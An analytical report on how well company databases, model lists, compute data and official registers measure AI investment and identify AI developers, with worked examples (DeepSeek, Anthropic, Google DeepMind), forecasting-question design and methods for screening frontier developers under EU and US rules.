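Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent nearly half a trillion dollars on capex in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. That is almost twice the OECD's world total for AI venture capital. The companies define capex differently when they announce results, and only some include finance leases, which are long rental contracts that work much like purchases. Epoch therefore used regulatory filings to add up cash spending and new finance leases for all five. Spending has kept rising, and Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune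 that the four companies other than Oracle spent more than $130 billion in a single quarter, an annual pace of more than $520 billion.

The gap also appears in the EU, where an experimental estimate puts AI-related investment in 2023 at up to €294 billion (about $318 billion). That is 2.6 times the OECD's figure for AI venture capital worldwide that year. Because €294 billion is an upper figure, it is better evidence that venture data miss most of the spending than of how much they miss.

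Adding capex to funding totals would count some computing twice, because AI developers pay partly with investors' money to rent servers that cloud companies bought with capex. Stanford HAI's chart of 2025 computing bills shows $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic, mostly for rented cloud capacity. For these two developers alone, the overlap could be as much as $23.1 billion.

Funding data can also mix a parent company's money with outside investment. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, announced a $16 billion funding round in February 2026, and Alphabet supplied a significant portion of it. A database that records the round in full counts Alphabet's money as outside investment.

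### DeepSeek before and after its first round

DeepSeek, a model developer in Hangzhou, began inside High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Its R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time, so it would not have qualified for a list of newly funded AI companies.

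DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round in June 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. The round valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion and made it China's most valuable AI start-up. *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資，估值在中國 AI 新創企業中最高* (2026), published by the Taiwanese news site TechNews, repeats a Wall Street Journal figure of more than $6.7 billion for the same round.

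Shortly before the "outside" round closed, Tech Times' *DeepSeek Targets $59 Billion in First-Ever Raise* (2026) reported that the founder, Liang, would put in 20 billion yuan himself. If he did, outsiders supplied about 30 billion yuan, or $4.4 billion. The largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang kept control of DeepSeek (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). By mid-July the company was already in talks about another round at a valuation of $70 billion, according to Jiang (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round*.

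The usual database rules count DeepSeek as a newly funded company in 2026, three years after it started. Jiang calls the June round a Series A, which PitchBook normally classes as early stage. If Quid records the full $7.4 billion, the deal will equal 60 percent of the private AI investment Quid found in China in 2025. Part of any jump in China's total for 2026 will therefore reflect a change in who pays for DeepSeek's work.

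An analyst can reduce this problem by keeping the money from DeepSeek's founder in a separate column and marking 2023 to 2025 as "self-funded, amount unknown", because a zero for those years would suggest that the company was inactive.

### Countries by money and by models

Stanford HAI has published two counts of the notable models of 2025, both from Epoch's list. *Research and Development* (2026) uses the list as of 12 February 2026, and the updated edition uses the list as of 22 April. The table shows both counts beside Quid's figures for private investment.

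| Country | Private investment in 2025, billions of dollars | Rank by investment | Notable models, February | Notable models, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 1 | 50 | 59 |
| China | 12.4 | 2 | 30 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 4.4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 12 | 5 | 8 |

The United States leads China 23 to 1 in private investment but only 1.7 to 1 in notable models, whichever snapshot the analyst uses. South Korea ranks twelfth in investment and third in models. Private investment per notable model is about $4.8 billion in the United States, $350 million in China and $220 million in South Korea. These figures don't measure what the models cost, because much of the US money went to firms that train none, and much of the Chinese and Korean work needed no outside investors. LG AI Research, part of the Korean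 industrial group LG, has four notable models, half of South Korea's total.

The model list also lags behind releases. Epoch aims to add the most prominent models within days, but others can take months. In the February snapshot, the number of notable models fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025. By April the 2025 count was 102, which turned the fall into a rise, although the text of the updated edition still describes a decline. The comparison is approximate because, according to Stanford HAI, the chart of yearly totals may omit some models.

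Late additions don't explain every change. The total rose by seven models between the snapshots while the US count rose by nine, so at least two models already on the list must have gained an American credit. South Korea's count rose by 60 percent in ten weeks. A difference of two or three models is therefore too small to support a conclusion.

### Models from organisations without a funding round

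Stanford HAI's updated chart of the 20 most productive organisations can be sorted by how each paid for its work in 2025. A model that two organisations built together counts once for each.

| Source of money in 2025 | Organisations and their notable models | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies and large corporate groups | Google 14, Alibaba 11, LG AI Research 4, Meta 4, Nvidia 3, Baidu 1 | 37 |
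| Private companies using their own or their owners' money | DeepSeek 4, ByteDance 3, Ant Group 1 | 8 |
| Universities, public laboratories and non-profits | Tsinghua University 4, University of Illinois 3, Shanghai AI Lab 2, Allen Institute for AI 1, CUHK Shenzhen Research Institute 1 | 11 |
| Companies that depend on funding rounds | OpenAI 20, Anthropic 7, xAI 5, Moonshot 3, Z.ai 3, MiniMax 2 | 40 |

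Organisations in the first three rows earned 56 of the 96 credits, or 58 percent. The rows are sorted by ownership, not by a search of each firm's database record. ByteDance and Ant Group raised money from outside investors earlier, and moving them to the last row lowers the number to 52. Google and Alibaba also had venture investors long ago, but a record of Google's funding in 1999 does not help find a model it trained in 2025.

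Excluding universities, public laboratories and non-profits, self-funded companies earned 45 of the remaining 85 credits, or 41 if ByteDance and Ant Group are not counted as self-funded. So about half of the notable models that companies produced in 2025 came from firms that a total of that year's funding rounds would leave out.

### How Epoch chooses models and assigns countries

A model is on the notable list if it meets at least one of Epoch AI's criteria:

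- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark
- similar historical significance, or notability that Epoch's staff judge to be comparable

The cost criterion gets stricter as training gets more expensive. If the most expensive model so far cost $500 million, a new one qualifies on cost only if it cost more than $5 million, so a cheap but capable model has to qualify some other way. Epoch's pages also give different citation thresholds. The public dataset page sets the threshold at 1,000, though the difference matters little for models released last year, because few have had time to reach either threshold.

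From a family of related models, Epoch prefers to list the version that used the most computing power, but it can add other versions that are notable in their own right. A company that gives each release a separate name may therefore have more entries than one that releases a single family in ten sizes.

Chinese models have been less likely than others to count as notable, so Epoch AI used its full list of models when it studied the computing power behind them. That list has 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are notable, according to Epoch AI's documentation. China's count of 35 notable models is probably too low relative to the US count, so the true US lead may be smaller than 1.7 to 1.

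Stanford HAI and Epoch also describe different rules for assigning models to countries. Stanford HAI uses the institutions of a paper's authors, while Epoch's country field gives the country of the developing organisation, or "Multinational" if the organisation is associated with several. The UK is credited with only one notable model for 2025, despite DeepMind's London staff, which suggests that the published counts rely on Epoch's field. An analyst who needs to know where Google DeepMind's researchers are located has to check authors' affiliations directly.

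### Computing power

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so it leaves out smaller makers, including several in China.

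Chip owners often rent their chips to other companies. Epoch AI estimates from the electric power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about a tenth of the world total, but much of it appears under cloud companies in the ownership data. Epoch also concludes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A ranking of chip owners is therefore a poor substitute for a ranking of model developers.

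To see how a conversion from power works, suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking:

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 71,000 chips

If the operator has filled only half the building, the estimate is twice the true number. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so the analyst also needs to know which chips are inside. Counting buildings is much less informative. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a small office facility counts the same as a campus that trains models.

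The computing power behind a single model can be a better link between a developer and its capability. Epoch uses Meta's Llama 2 70B as an example and calculates the number of arithmetic operations in two ways. One multiplies Meta's reported chip-hours by the chip's speed and by the share of that speed the training used:

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 311.84 trillion operations per second × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³

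The other multiplies the model's 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and by a standard factor of six:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³

The results differ by 9 percent. Both methods need information that companies increasingly keep private. Epoch has training compute for 38 percent of the models in its full list, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of several of their largest models. For these, Epoch may have to estimate training compute from benchmark scores, which makes the estimate a weaker check on claims about capability.

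### Counting researchers from online profiles

Online profiles can reveal AI work at companies that raise no money and publish no models. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, used LinkedIn to look for machine-learning researchers in IT consultancies. They drew 2,121 organisations from Crunchbase, research papers and web searches, and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services and together had about 3.27 million employees.

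Two reviewers rated 585 profiles by hand. The team used the ratings to test keyword filters and language-model prompts, then combined the results in a statistical model. The median estimate was 1,121 researchers across all 403 firms, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165. The team found no researchers in almost a third of the firms.

The method recognised 79 percent of real researchers, its sensitivity, and correctly rejected 92.6 percent of everyone else, its specificity. When researchers are rare, the second figure matters far more. Take an invented consultancy with 1,000 staff, of whom 10 are researchers. At those rates the method flags 8 of the 10, plus 73 of the other 990. An analyst can correct the 81 flagged profiles with this formula:

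share of researchers = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.081 − 0.074) ÷ 0.716 ≈ 0.01, or 10 researchers

But the answer is very sensitive to specificity. The formula gives about 2 researchers at 92 percent and about 16 at 93 percent.

If an AI developer has 1,000 staff, including 500 researchers, the method flags about 432 people. The corrected estimate only varies between 496 and 503 with the same change in specificity. Profiles should therefore work much better for specialist developers than for very large firms with a few AI teams.

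The study's median estimate for Anthropic, 9 research staff out of 2,000, seems to contradict this. Schons and colleagues call it implausibly low and explain that they had no language-model ratings of Anthropic's profiles, so their software used assumptions from consultancies, where researchers are rare. Estimating research staff at AI developers this way would require assumptions specific to those companies, or ratings of the actual profiles.

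The search was in English and relied on Crunchbase and LinkedIn, so it probably missed many firms outside Western countries. China is especially difficult to cover because LinkedIn closed its last app for the mainland in 2023. Author lists are a better starting point there. DeepSeek's technical reports credit many contributors, although author lists can include people who have since left and omit staff who worked on other projects.

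### Official registers

China's register of generative AI services is a useful check on company data because the law requires companies to file. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public in China generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The agency publishes lists showing each service, the company responsible, and the place and date of filing.

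An analyst can look up every filing company in Crunchbase or PEData, as CSET did with names from web pages, and count how many the database contains and how many it labels as AI. The register may include little-known firms that are absent from CSET's web text, if they offer a public chatbot.

The register lists services, and one company can file several, sometimes through different subsidiaries. A filing also doesn't prove that the company trained its own model from scratch. Adding up the entries would therefore overstate the number of model developers in China. The register also omits models that companies use only internally.

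### Merging the evidence into one table

These sources share few identifiers, so most of the work is matching names. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, provide a public dataset that can help, with ownership, investment and supply links among about 9,700 organisations. They started with 36 model developers, searched Google month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from the documents they found.

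The dataset uses no PitchBook records so that anyone can read the text behind a link between organisations. It omits private deals that no public document mentions, and it is most complete around the 36 names it started from. Those names do not include LG AI Research, Moonshot or Z.ai, although each had three or four notable models in 2025. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that two organisations are unconnected.

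An analyst can build the merged table in five steps:

1. Combine the names from the company database, Epoch's model list, the chip data and any official register. Starting from the company database alone would leave out universities and corporate laboratories.
2. Give each organisation one identifier and list its other names. Epoch keeps Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organisations, while Stanford HAI puts DeepMind's models under Google.
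3. Keep a laboratory and its parent in separate rows and link them, with a date for the link.
4. Put funding, internal spending, models, computing power and staff in separate columns, each with a source and a date. Write "not covered" where a source couldn't have found the organisation, and keep zero for cases where someone looked and found nothing.
5. Mark an organisation as a model developer if there is direct evidence that it trained a general-purpose model, whatever its label or funding.

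When sources disagree, the table uses the one closest to the event. For example, it uses company accounts rather than a chart that summarises them, and a released model rather than a classifier's guess about the company's staff. If two sources are equally close, the table gives both values as a range. A blank in one source doesn't cancel an entry in another. Someone should check by hand any conflict that determines whether an organisation is counted.

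A company's own statements are good evidence of what it spent or how many people it employs, but a claim that it trained a leading model needs support from a paper, a test by outsiders or the model itself.

### Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Anthropic in the table

Applied to three developers, the procedure gives these entries for 2025:

| | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
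| Headquarters | London | Hangzhou | San Francisco |
| Parent company | Alphabet | None confirmed; founder in control | None |
| Outside funding rounds | None | None recorded | $3.5 billion and $13 billion, plus a November pledge of up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia |
| Other evidence on spending | An unknown part of Alphabet's $91.4 billion capex | High-Flyer's support, amount unknown | $6.8 billion on computing |
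| Notable models | At most 14, the total for Google | 4 | 7 |
| Computing power | An unknown share of Google's chips | Not covered | Well below OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents |
| Research staff | Not covered | Not covered | Unknown, out of about 2,000 employees |

All three develop models, but a list of companies that raised money in 2025 would include only Anthropic, which accounts for 7 of the 25 models.

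For Google DeepMind, the sources disagree on Alphabet's capital expenditure. The $91.4 billion figure comes from the company's accounts, so it replaces Stanford HAI's figure of more than $150 billion. It belongs in Alphabet's row, and DeepMind's row should only refer to it, because entering it in both would count it twice in any total. The 14 models also belong under Google until the analyst has sorted them by laboratory.

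The main conflict in the data on DeepSeek is over the size of its 2026 funding round. Both published amounts come from news reports, so neither takes priority, and the table for 2026 should give a range of $6.7 to $7.4 billion. It should also record the amount in yuan, because the exchange rate may explain part of the difference. The founder's 20 billion yuan should have its own entry, marked as planned until a later source confirms that he paid it.

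Anthropic's funding, AI models and computing bill all indicate that it is a large developer, which is inconsistent with the estimate of 9 researchers. That estimate came from a model built for consultancies, and Anthropic's seven notable AI models are much more direct evidence. The analyst should therefore discard the estimate and record the number of researchers as unknown, then rate a sample of staff profiles by hand if the number matters.

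## Using the results to forecast AI and to monitor its developers

A corrected table of AI firms can still be useful for forecasting if it undercounts firms by the same share every year, because forecasters mostly want trends. Regulators need names, and for them one missing developer can matter more than a thousand mislabeled firms.

### How errors enter a growth rate

Since the number of labelled firms equals true firms × recall ÷ precision, growth between two years works out as

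1 + recorded growth = (1 + true growth) × (new recall ÷ old recall) × (old precision ÷ new precision)

If a database includes 60 percent of AI firms every year, the recall term is 1 and the measured growth rate is correct, although every yearly count is 40 percent too low. If recall rises from 60 to 80 percent, the term is 1.33, so the recorded number grows by a third when the real number has not changed and doubles when the real number has grown by half.

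A fall in precision also creates false growth. When vendors apply the AI label more widely, recall usually rises and precision falls, so the two errors multiply. If precision fell from 80 to 65 percent while recall rose from 60 to 80 percent, the false growth would be 64 percent.

Extending such a trend makes the error larger. A spurious increase of one third over four years is about 7.5 percent a year, and eight more years at that rate would add another 78 percent. But recall can't exceed 100 percent, so a rise from 80 percent can add at most another 25 percent.

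A constant error still matters when the forecast is a date, such as the year when spending passes some level:

error in years = ln(1 + error in level) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

If a series is a third too high, the forecast date for reaching a given level is about five months too early when the series doubles every year, and about three years too early when it grows by 10 percent a year. Forecasts of the number of developers, which grows slowly, therefore need better company data than forecasts of spending on computing.

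### From funding to computing power and revenue

A forecaster can turn funding into computing power by estimating the share that developers spend on chips and dividing by the price of computing. Take Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and assume that training uses 40 percent of that speed and that an hour's rental costs $2. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train then needs

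10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million

Failed runs, experiments and salaries add to the cost. A 20 percent error in the funding figure changes the result as much as a 20 percent error in the rental price, and the rental price is often less certain.

As AI developers grow, revenue gradually replaces funding as the main source of their budgets, so errors in funding data matter less. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends trends in investment, computing power and the revenue of AI laboratories, which has been tripling each year. At that rate, a developer that raises $40 billion every year and earns $10 billion in the first would earn $90 billion in the third. If a database overstates its annual funding by $10 billion, the estimate of its budget is 20 percent too high in year one but only 8 percent too high in year three.

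By then the revenue forecast matters more, and forecasters have tended to set it too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast in a 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth. This was even though half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

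The choice of series can outweigh every other decision. This table takes the yearly growth in two published totals for AI investment and simply continues it to 2030:

| Series and first year | Yearly growth to 2025 | Implied total for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, from 2021 | 0.1% | $260 billion |
| Stanford HAI, from 2021 | 24% | $1.0 trillion |
| OECD, from 2023 | 45% | $1.6 trillion |
| Stanford HAI, from 2023 | 82% | $6.8 trillion |

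The highest of the four forecasts is 26 times the lowest. Funding peaked in 2021 and hit a low in 2023, so the choice of starting year affects the forecast as much as the choice of vendor. None of the four is a good forecast, but showing only one would hide how much uncertainty the data leave.

### Forecasting questions that depend on a vendor

Forecasting platforms and expert panels ask people to predict a figure before it is published, then score the predictions once it appears. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked the panel to predict global private investment in AI in 2027 and 2030, to be scored against Our World in Data's figures. The median forecast for 2030 was $260 billion, twice the $130 billion listed in the question for 2024.

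Whether investment passed that level in 2025, five years early, depends on the source:

| Measure of AI investment in 2025 | Billions of dollars | Above $260 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, venture capital | 258.7 | No |
| Stanford HAI, private investment, in 2021 dollars | About 290 | Yes |
| Stanford HAI, private investment, in current dollars | 344.7 | Yes |
| Stanford HAI, corporate investment | 581.7 | Yes |

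Forecasters could easily have mixed up the last three. The question asked for "billion USD" without giving a price year, but its baseline appears to be in 2021 dollars. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives growth of 127.5 percent for 2025, which implies about $151.5 billion for 2024 in current dollars. US consumer prices rose about 16 percent from 2021 to 2024, so that is roughly $131 billion in 2021 dollars. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026), the current version of the baseline chart, also uses 2021 dollars. An expert thinking in current dollars therefore started from a figure 14 percent too low.

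The question also linked to different charts for the baseline and the settlement. The settlement chart, Our World in Data's breakdown of corporate investment by type, has one line for private investment and another for the total. The question's wording, "total global private AI investment", best fits the private line, but someone settling it in a hurry could use the total by mistake.

A third candidate is Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which uses CSET's figures from Crunchbase and includes mergers and acquisitions. Six months earlier, the same series was called *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)*, a title that matches the panel's question almost word for word.

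It is good practice for a forecasting question about AI investment to name the edition of the data that will settle it, because later editions can change the figure for the same year. *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed $300 billion* (2023), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, specified the 2023 figure "as first published" in the AI Index for 2024. The 81 people who answered put the chance at 24 percent, and the question closed as No. Its background text put investment in 2021 at $176.47 billion, from the 2022 edition. The 2026 edition has about $360 billion for that same year, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's digest of the Index.

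If the question had been about 2021, it would have resolved No under the 2022 edition and Yes under the 2026 edition. Late reports are unlikely to explain a doubling, because they barely changed PitchBook's dollar totals. A wider AI label or a change in which deals Quid includes is a more plausible cause.

The date a database assigns to a large deal can change the answer to a forecasting question. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *AI Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026) attributes most of a 613 percent rise in the value of venture deals to OpenAI's $122 billion round. PitchBook-NVCA's figures imply about $268 billion of US venture investment that quarter. If PitchBook had dated the OpenAI round to April, the total would have been about $146 billion, and the answer to whether it would exceed $200 billion would have been no instead of yes.

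Metaculus' *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI* (2023) asks for forecasts for several years up to 2030. Only 11 people had answered, and the forecasts on its chart go no higher than about 8 to 1. The ratio for 2025 is 23 to 1 in Quid's data and 14 to 1 in Preqin's. Both are far above the forecasts, so the choice of vendor would not change which forecaster was closer, but it would change the scores. A companion question, *What will be the US : China ratio for the number of significant ML systems*, had a median forecast of about 4 to 1 from eight people for one of the years. The ratio in Epoch's data on notable models was 1.7 to 1 in 2025. If these forecasts are typical, people expected the ratios for investment and for models to be much closer to each other than they were.

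### A checklist for writing a question

1. Name the publisher, the chart and the exact line on it, and say which vendor supplies the data.
2. Fix the vintage. "As first published in the edition that covers the year" is the simplest rule, because later revisions can't reopen the question.
3. Say whether the dollars are current or constant, and give the price year.
4. List the deal types that count. Loans, acquisitions and sales of existing shares cause the most trouble.
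5. Say whether the date of closing or of announcement decides the year of a round, and how to treat money that arrives in stages. If the publisher doesn't explain its rule, accept the published figure and don't adjust it.
6. For a question about growth or a ratio, take both numbers from the same vintage.
7. Name a second source in case the series ends, as ETO's company tracker did in May 2026. Murphy and colleagues' fallback was an estimate by the institute with advice from at least three experts, which works but is harder to predict.
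8. Settle the question for a past year with two different vendors. If they give different answers, change the threshold or the definition.

A suitable forecasting question might be "What figure will the AI Index's 2028 edition, as first published, give for global private investment in AI in 2027, in current US dollars?" A second question that excludes the five largest funding rounds would show whether forecasters expect broad growth or a few very large deals.

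### Who needs a list of developers

Officials who enforce laws on advanced AI need to know which developers the laws cover. Developers normally have to come forward themselves, and a list of developers helps officials find the ones that don't. It also helps them decide how many evaluators to hire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of a rule requiring assessment before release depends on the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. It argues that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government staff could do the assessments faster and more independently than private firms.

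The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must write technical documentation for its model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, test for serious dangers, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission must publish a list of these models. These duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

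California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois. In July, two Republican representatives and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which sets duties that vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft from June defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, according to the news service ArcaMax.

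None of the federal proposals was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes two rivals to the FRONTIER Act: the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. According to Ripon Advance, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules by setting uniform national standards. Transformer reports that the revised version, like its two rivals, would leave stronger state laws in place. If one of the three passed in that form, developers could face both state and federal thresholds.

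| Rule | Threshold | In a company database? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | About 10²³ training operations, and the model generates text, speech, images or video (Commission guidelines) | No |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the Commission | No |
| California, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ training operations, including later fine-tuning | No |
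| California, large frontier developer | The same, plus more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates | Revenue only, for some firms |
| US draft of June 2026, large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Revenue only, for some firms |

No major company database records how many operations a company uses to train its models, but funding data can rule some companies out. On the assumptions above, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million, so a company with $12 million and no rich parent can afford neither. These costs fall as chips improve, so an analyst has to recalculate them at least once a year.

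Revenue is easier to find for listed companies. For private ones, vendors often lack it or give an estimate. California's rule also counts the revenue of affiliates, including companies under common control, so Google DeepMind has to count Alphabet's revenue, and High-Flyer's revenue could count for DeepSeek, whose founder controls both.

### The screening problem

Suppose that 30 of the 34,900 firms on PitchBook's AI list train frontier models, and that an analyst has a screen, perhaps a language model that reads descriptions and job adverts. It catches 95 percent of the 30 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

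- real developers flagged: 0.95 × 30 = 28.5
- other firms flagged: 0.01 × 34,870 ≈ 349
- share of flagged firms that are real: 28.5 ÷ (28.5 + 349) ≈ 7.5 percent

Only about one in thirteen of the companies the screen flags is a frontier developer. Most flags are wrong because frontier developers are so rare, even though the screen is much more accurate than any labelling method in this field is known to be. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of other companies, 45 percent of its flags would be correct.

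Finding new developers is harder still, since officials already know most of the 30. If 25 are well known and only 5 are unknown, the screen finds on average 4.75 new developers among the same 349 false alarms, or about one in every 74 unfamiliar companies flagged.

The screen also misses every developer outside the database, and adjusting the screen can't fix that. If ten more developers work in universities, public laboratories or companies that PitchBook doesn't label as AI, the screen finds 28.5 of 40, or 71 percent.

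### A two-stage design

The usual remedy in medicine is to follow a cheap test with an expensive one, and the same design works here.

Stage one should flag too many firms rather than too few. The analyst first puts all known developers, taken from Epoch's model list and official registers, straight on the final list. The analyst then screens all other firms using the database's text and a financial test, such as total funding above $100 million or a parent company that could pay for a large training run. The financial test has to include the parent, or it will miss laboratories that are funded internally.

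Stage two needs a different kind of evidence, because a firm that describes itself misleadingly in its profile will probably do so on its website too. Checkers look for contracts for large numbers of chips, papers on training methods, released models, and job adverts for engineers who run training across thousands of chips. At two hours per firm, one person would need about 19 weeks to check 377 firms.

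If stage two correctly passes 90 percent of the real developers and wrongly passes 2 percent of the other firms, it cuts the 377 firms to about 33, of which 26 are real developers. Leaving out the developers already known, about eleven firms remain, including about four of the five unknown developers. Officials could write to all eleven and ask whether they develop AI.

Running the screen on known developers, with their names and model releases removed from the text, is a better test of what it misses than checking 300 random firms it didn't flag. The random check would be nearly useless because only one or two of the more than 34,000 unflagged firms are real developers. If the screen catches all of 20 known developers, its true detection rate is probably above 86 percent. Even that is optimistic, because famous firms have fuller records than obscure ones.

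### Are the developers already known by name?

Many people who work on frontier AI policy would say that screening company databases for developers adds little, and they have a good case. A screen that is right one time in 74 would mostly waste officials' time. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors speak of a "handful of companies", and the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five laboratories. The 20 most productive organisations in 2025 earned 96 credits for notable models, and 57 of those went to the top five. Developers also publicise their models because they want customers. A training run of 70 million chip-hours is hard to hide from the few companies that can supply the computing power, so a regulator can ask the cloud providers directly.

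The opposing argument is that company data can identify developers earlier. California's law covers a developer once it begins training a frontier model, before it has anything to release. A company without a wealthy parent must first raise money and hire people who know how to train such a model. Researchers who leave a large laboratory to found a new one appear in funding news and on LinkedIn long before their models appear on a leaderboard. A loan to a cloud company for a new data center can also point to a future training site before any developer has rented it.

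Five fairly recent entrants allow a rough test. The dates come from the companies' public announcements and news reports:

| Developer | Started | First outside money | First model or product | First public sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | April 2023 | June 2023 | September 2023 | Funding |
| Safe Superintelligence, led by a former OpenAI chief scientist | June 2024 | September 2024 | None when it raised the money | Founders' announcement |
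| Thinking Machines Lab, led by a former OpenAI technology chief | February 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025, a tool for adapting other developers' models | Founders' announcement |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | June 2026 | November 2023 | Its models |
| LG AI Research | 2020 | None | 2021 | Parent company's announcement |

Company data would have given the first warning only for Mistral, about three months before its first model, and only if a vendor had recorded the funding round promptly. For the two OpenAI spin-offs, news reports came before the company data. For DeepSeek, the funding record appeared more than two years after the first model.

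That mostly supports the first view, but the test is biased towards it, because an obscure entrant that nobody noticed can't be in the table. All five entrants are famous, and each became known without a database partly because journalists follow well-known founders. A team from a less famous laboratory, writing in a language that few reporters read, would be more likely to appear first in funding or hiring data.

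Funding data, unlike names, also indicate what a developer can afford. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in its first round, enough for about seven runs of 10²⁶ operations at the assumed price. It had no product, so even if it had trained a model above the threshold, it would not have met the revenue test for a large frontier developer, and the heavier duties in California's law would not have applied. Searching by revenue would miss such companies until they had customers.

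A reasonable compromise is to monitor the known developers by name and to review every AI funding round above $100 million as it appears. Quid recorded 344 such rounds in 2025, about seven a week. The rest of the 34,900 can wait for an annual two-stage screen.

### How many developers to expect

The best published forecast counts models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how much computing power will be available for AI, then divides the part used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. It gives these totals for the end of 2028:

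| Training operations | Models above the line, 90 percent interval | Developers, if each has trained ten | Developers, if each has trained five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | 103 to 306 | 10 to 31 | 21 to 61 |
| 10²⁶ (California) | 45 to 148 | 5 to 15 | 9 to 30 |

The last two columns divide the number of models by an assumed number of models per developer. Developers that reach 10²⁶ operations have usually trained several smaller models first, so ten models may be a better assumption for the largest developers, and five or fewer for newcomers. The forecast is probably too low, because it is based on the pattern in Epoch's list of notable models, which leaves out many others. The forecast number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows faster every year.

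At the low end of the forecast, an office of a few dozen people could know every developer by name, and company data would help only a little. At the high end, with 61 developers above the European threshold, some of them new and some abroad, officials would need a systematic way to find them. The forecast interval is too wide to tell which situation regulators will face in 2028. They could learn sooner by counting, at the end of each year, how many newly discovered developers were already in a company database with the right label.
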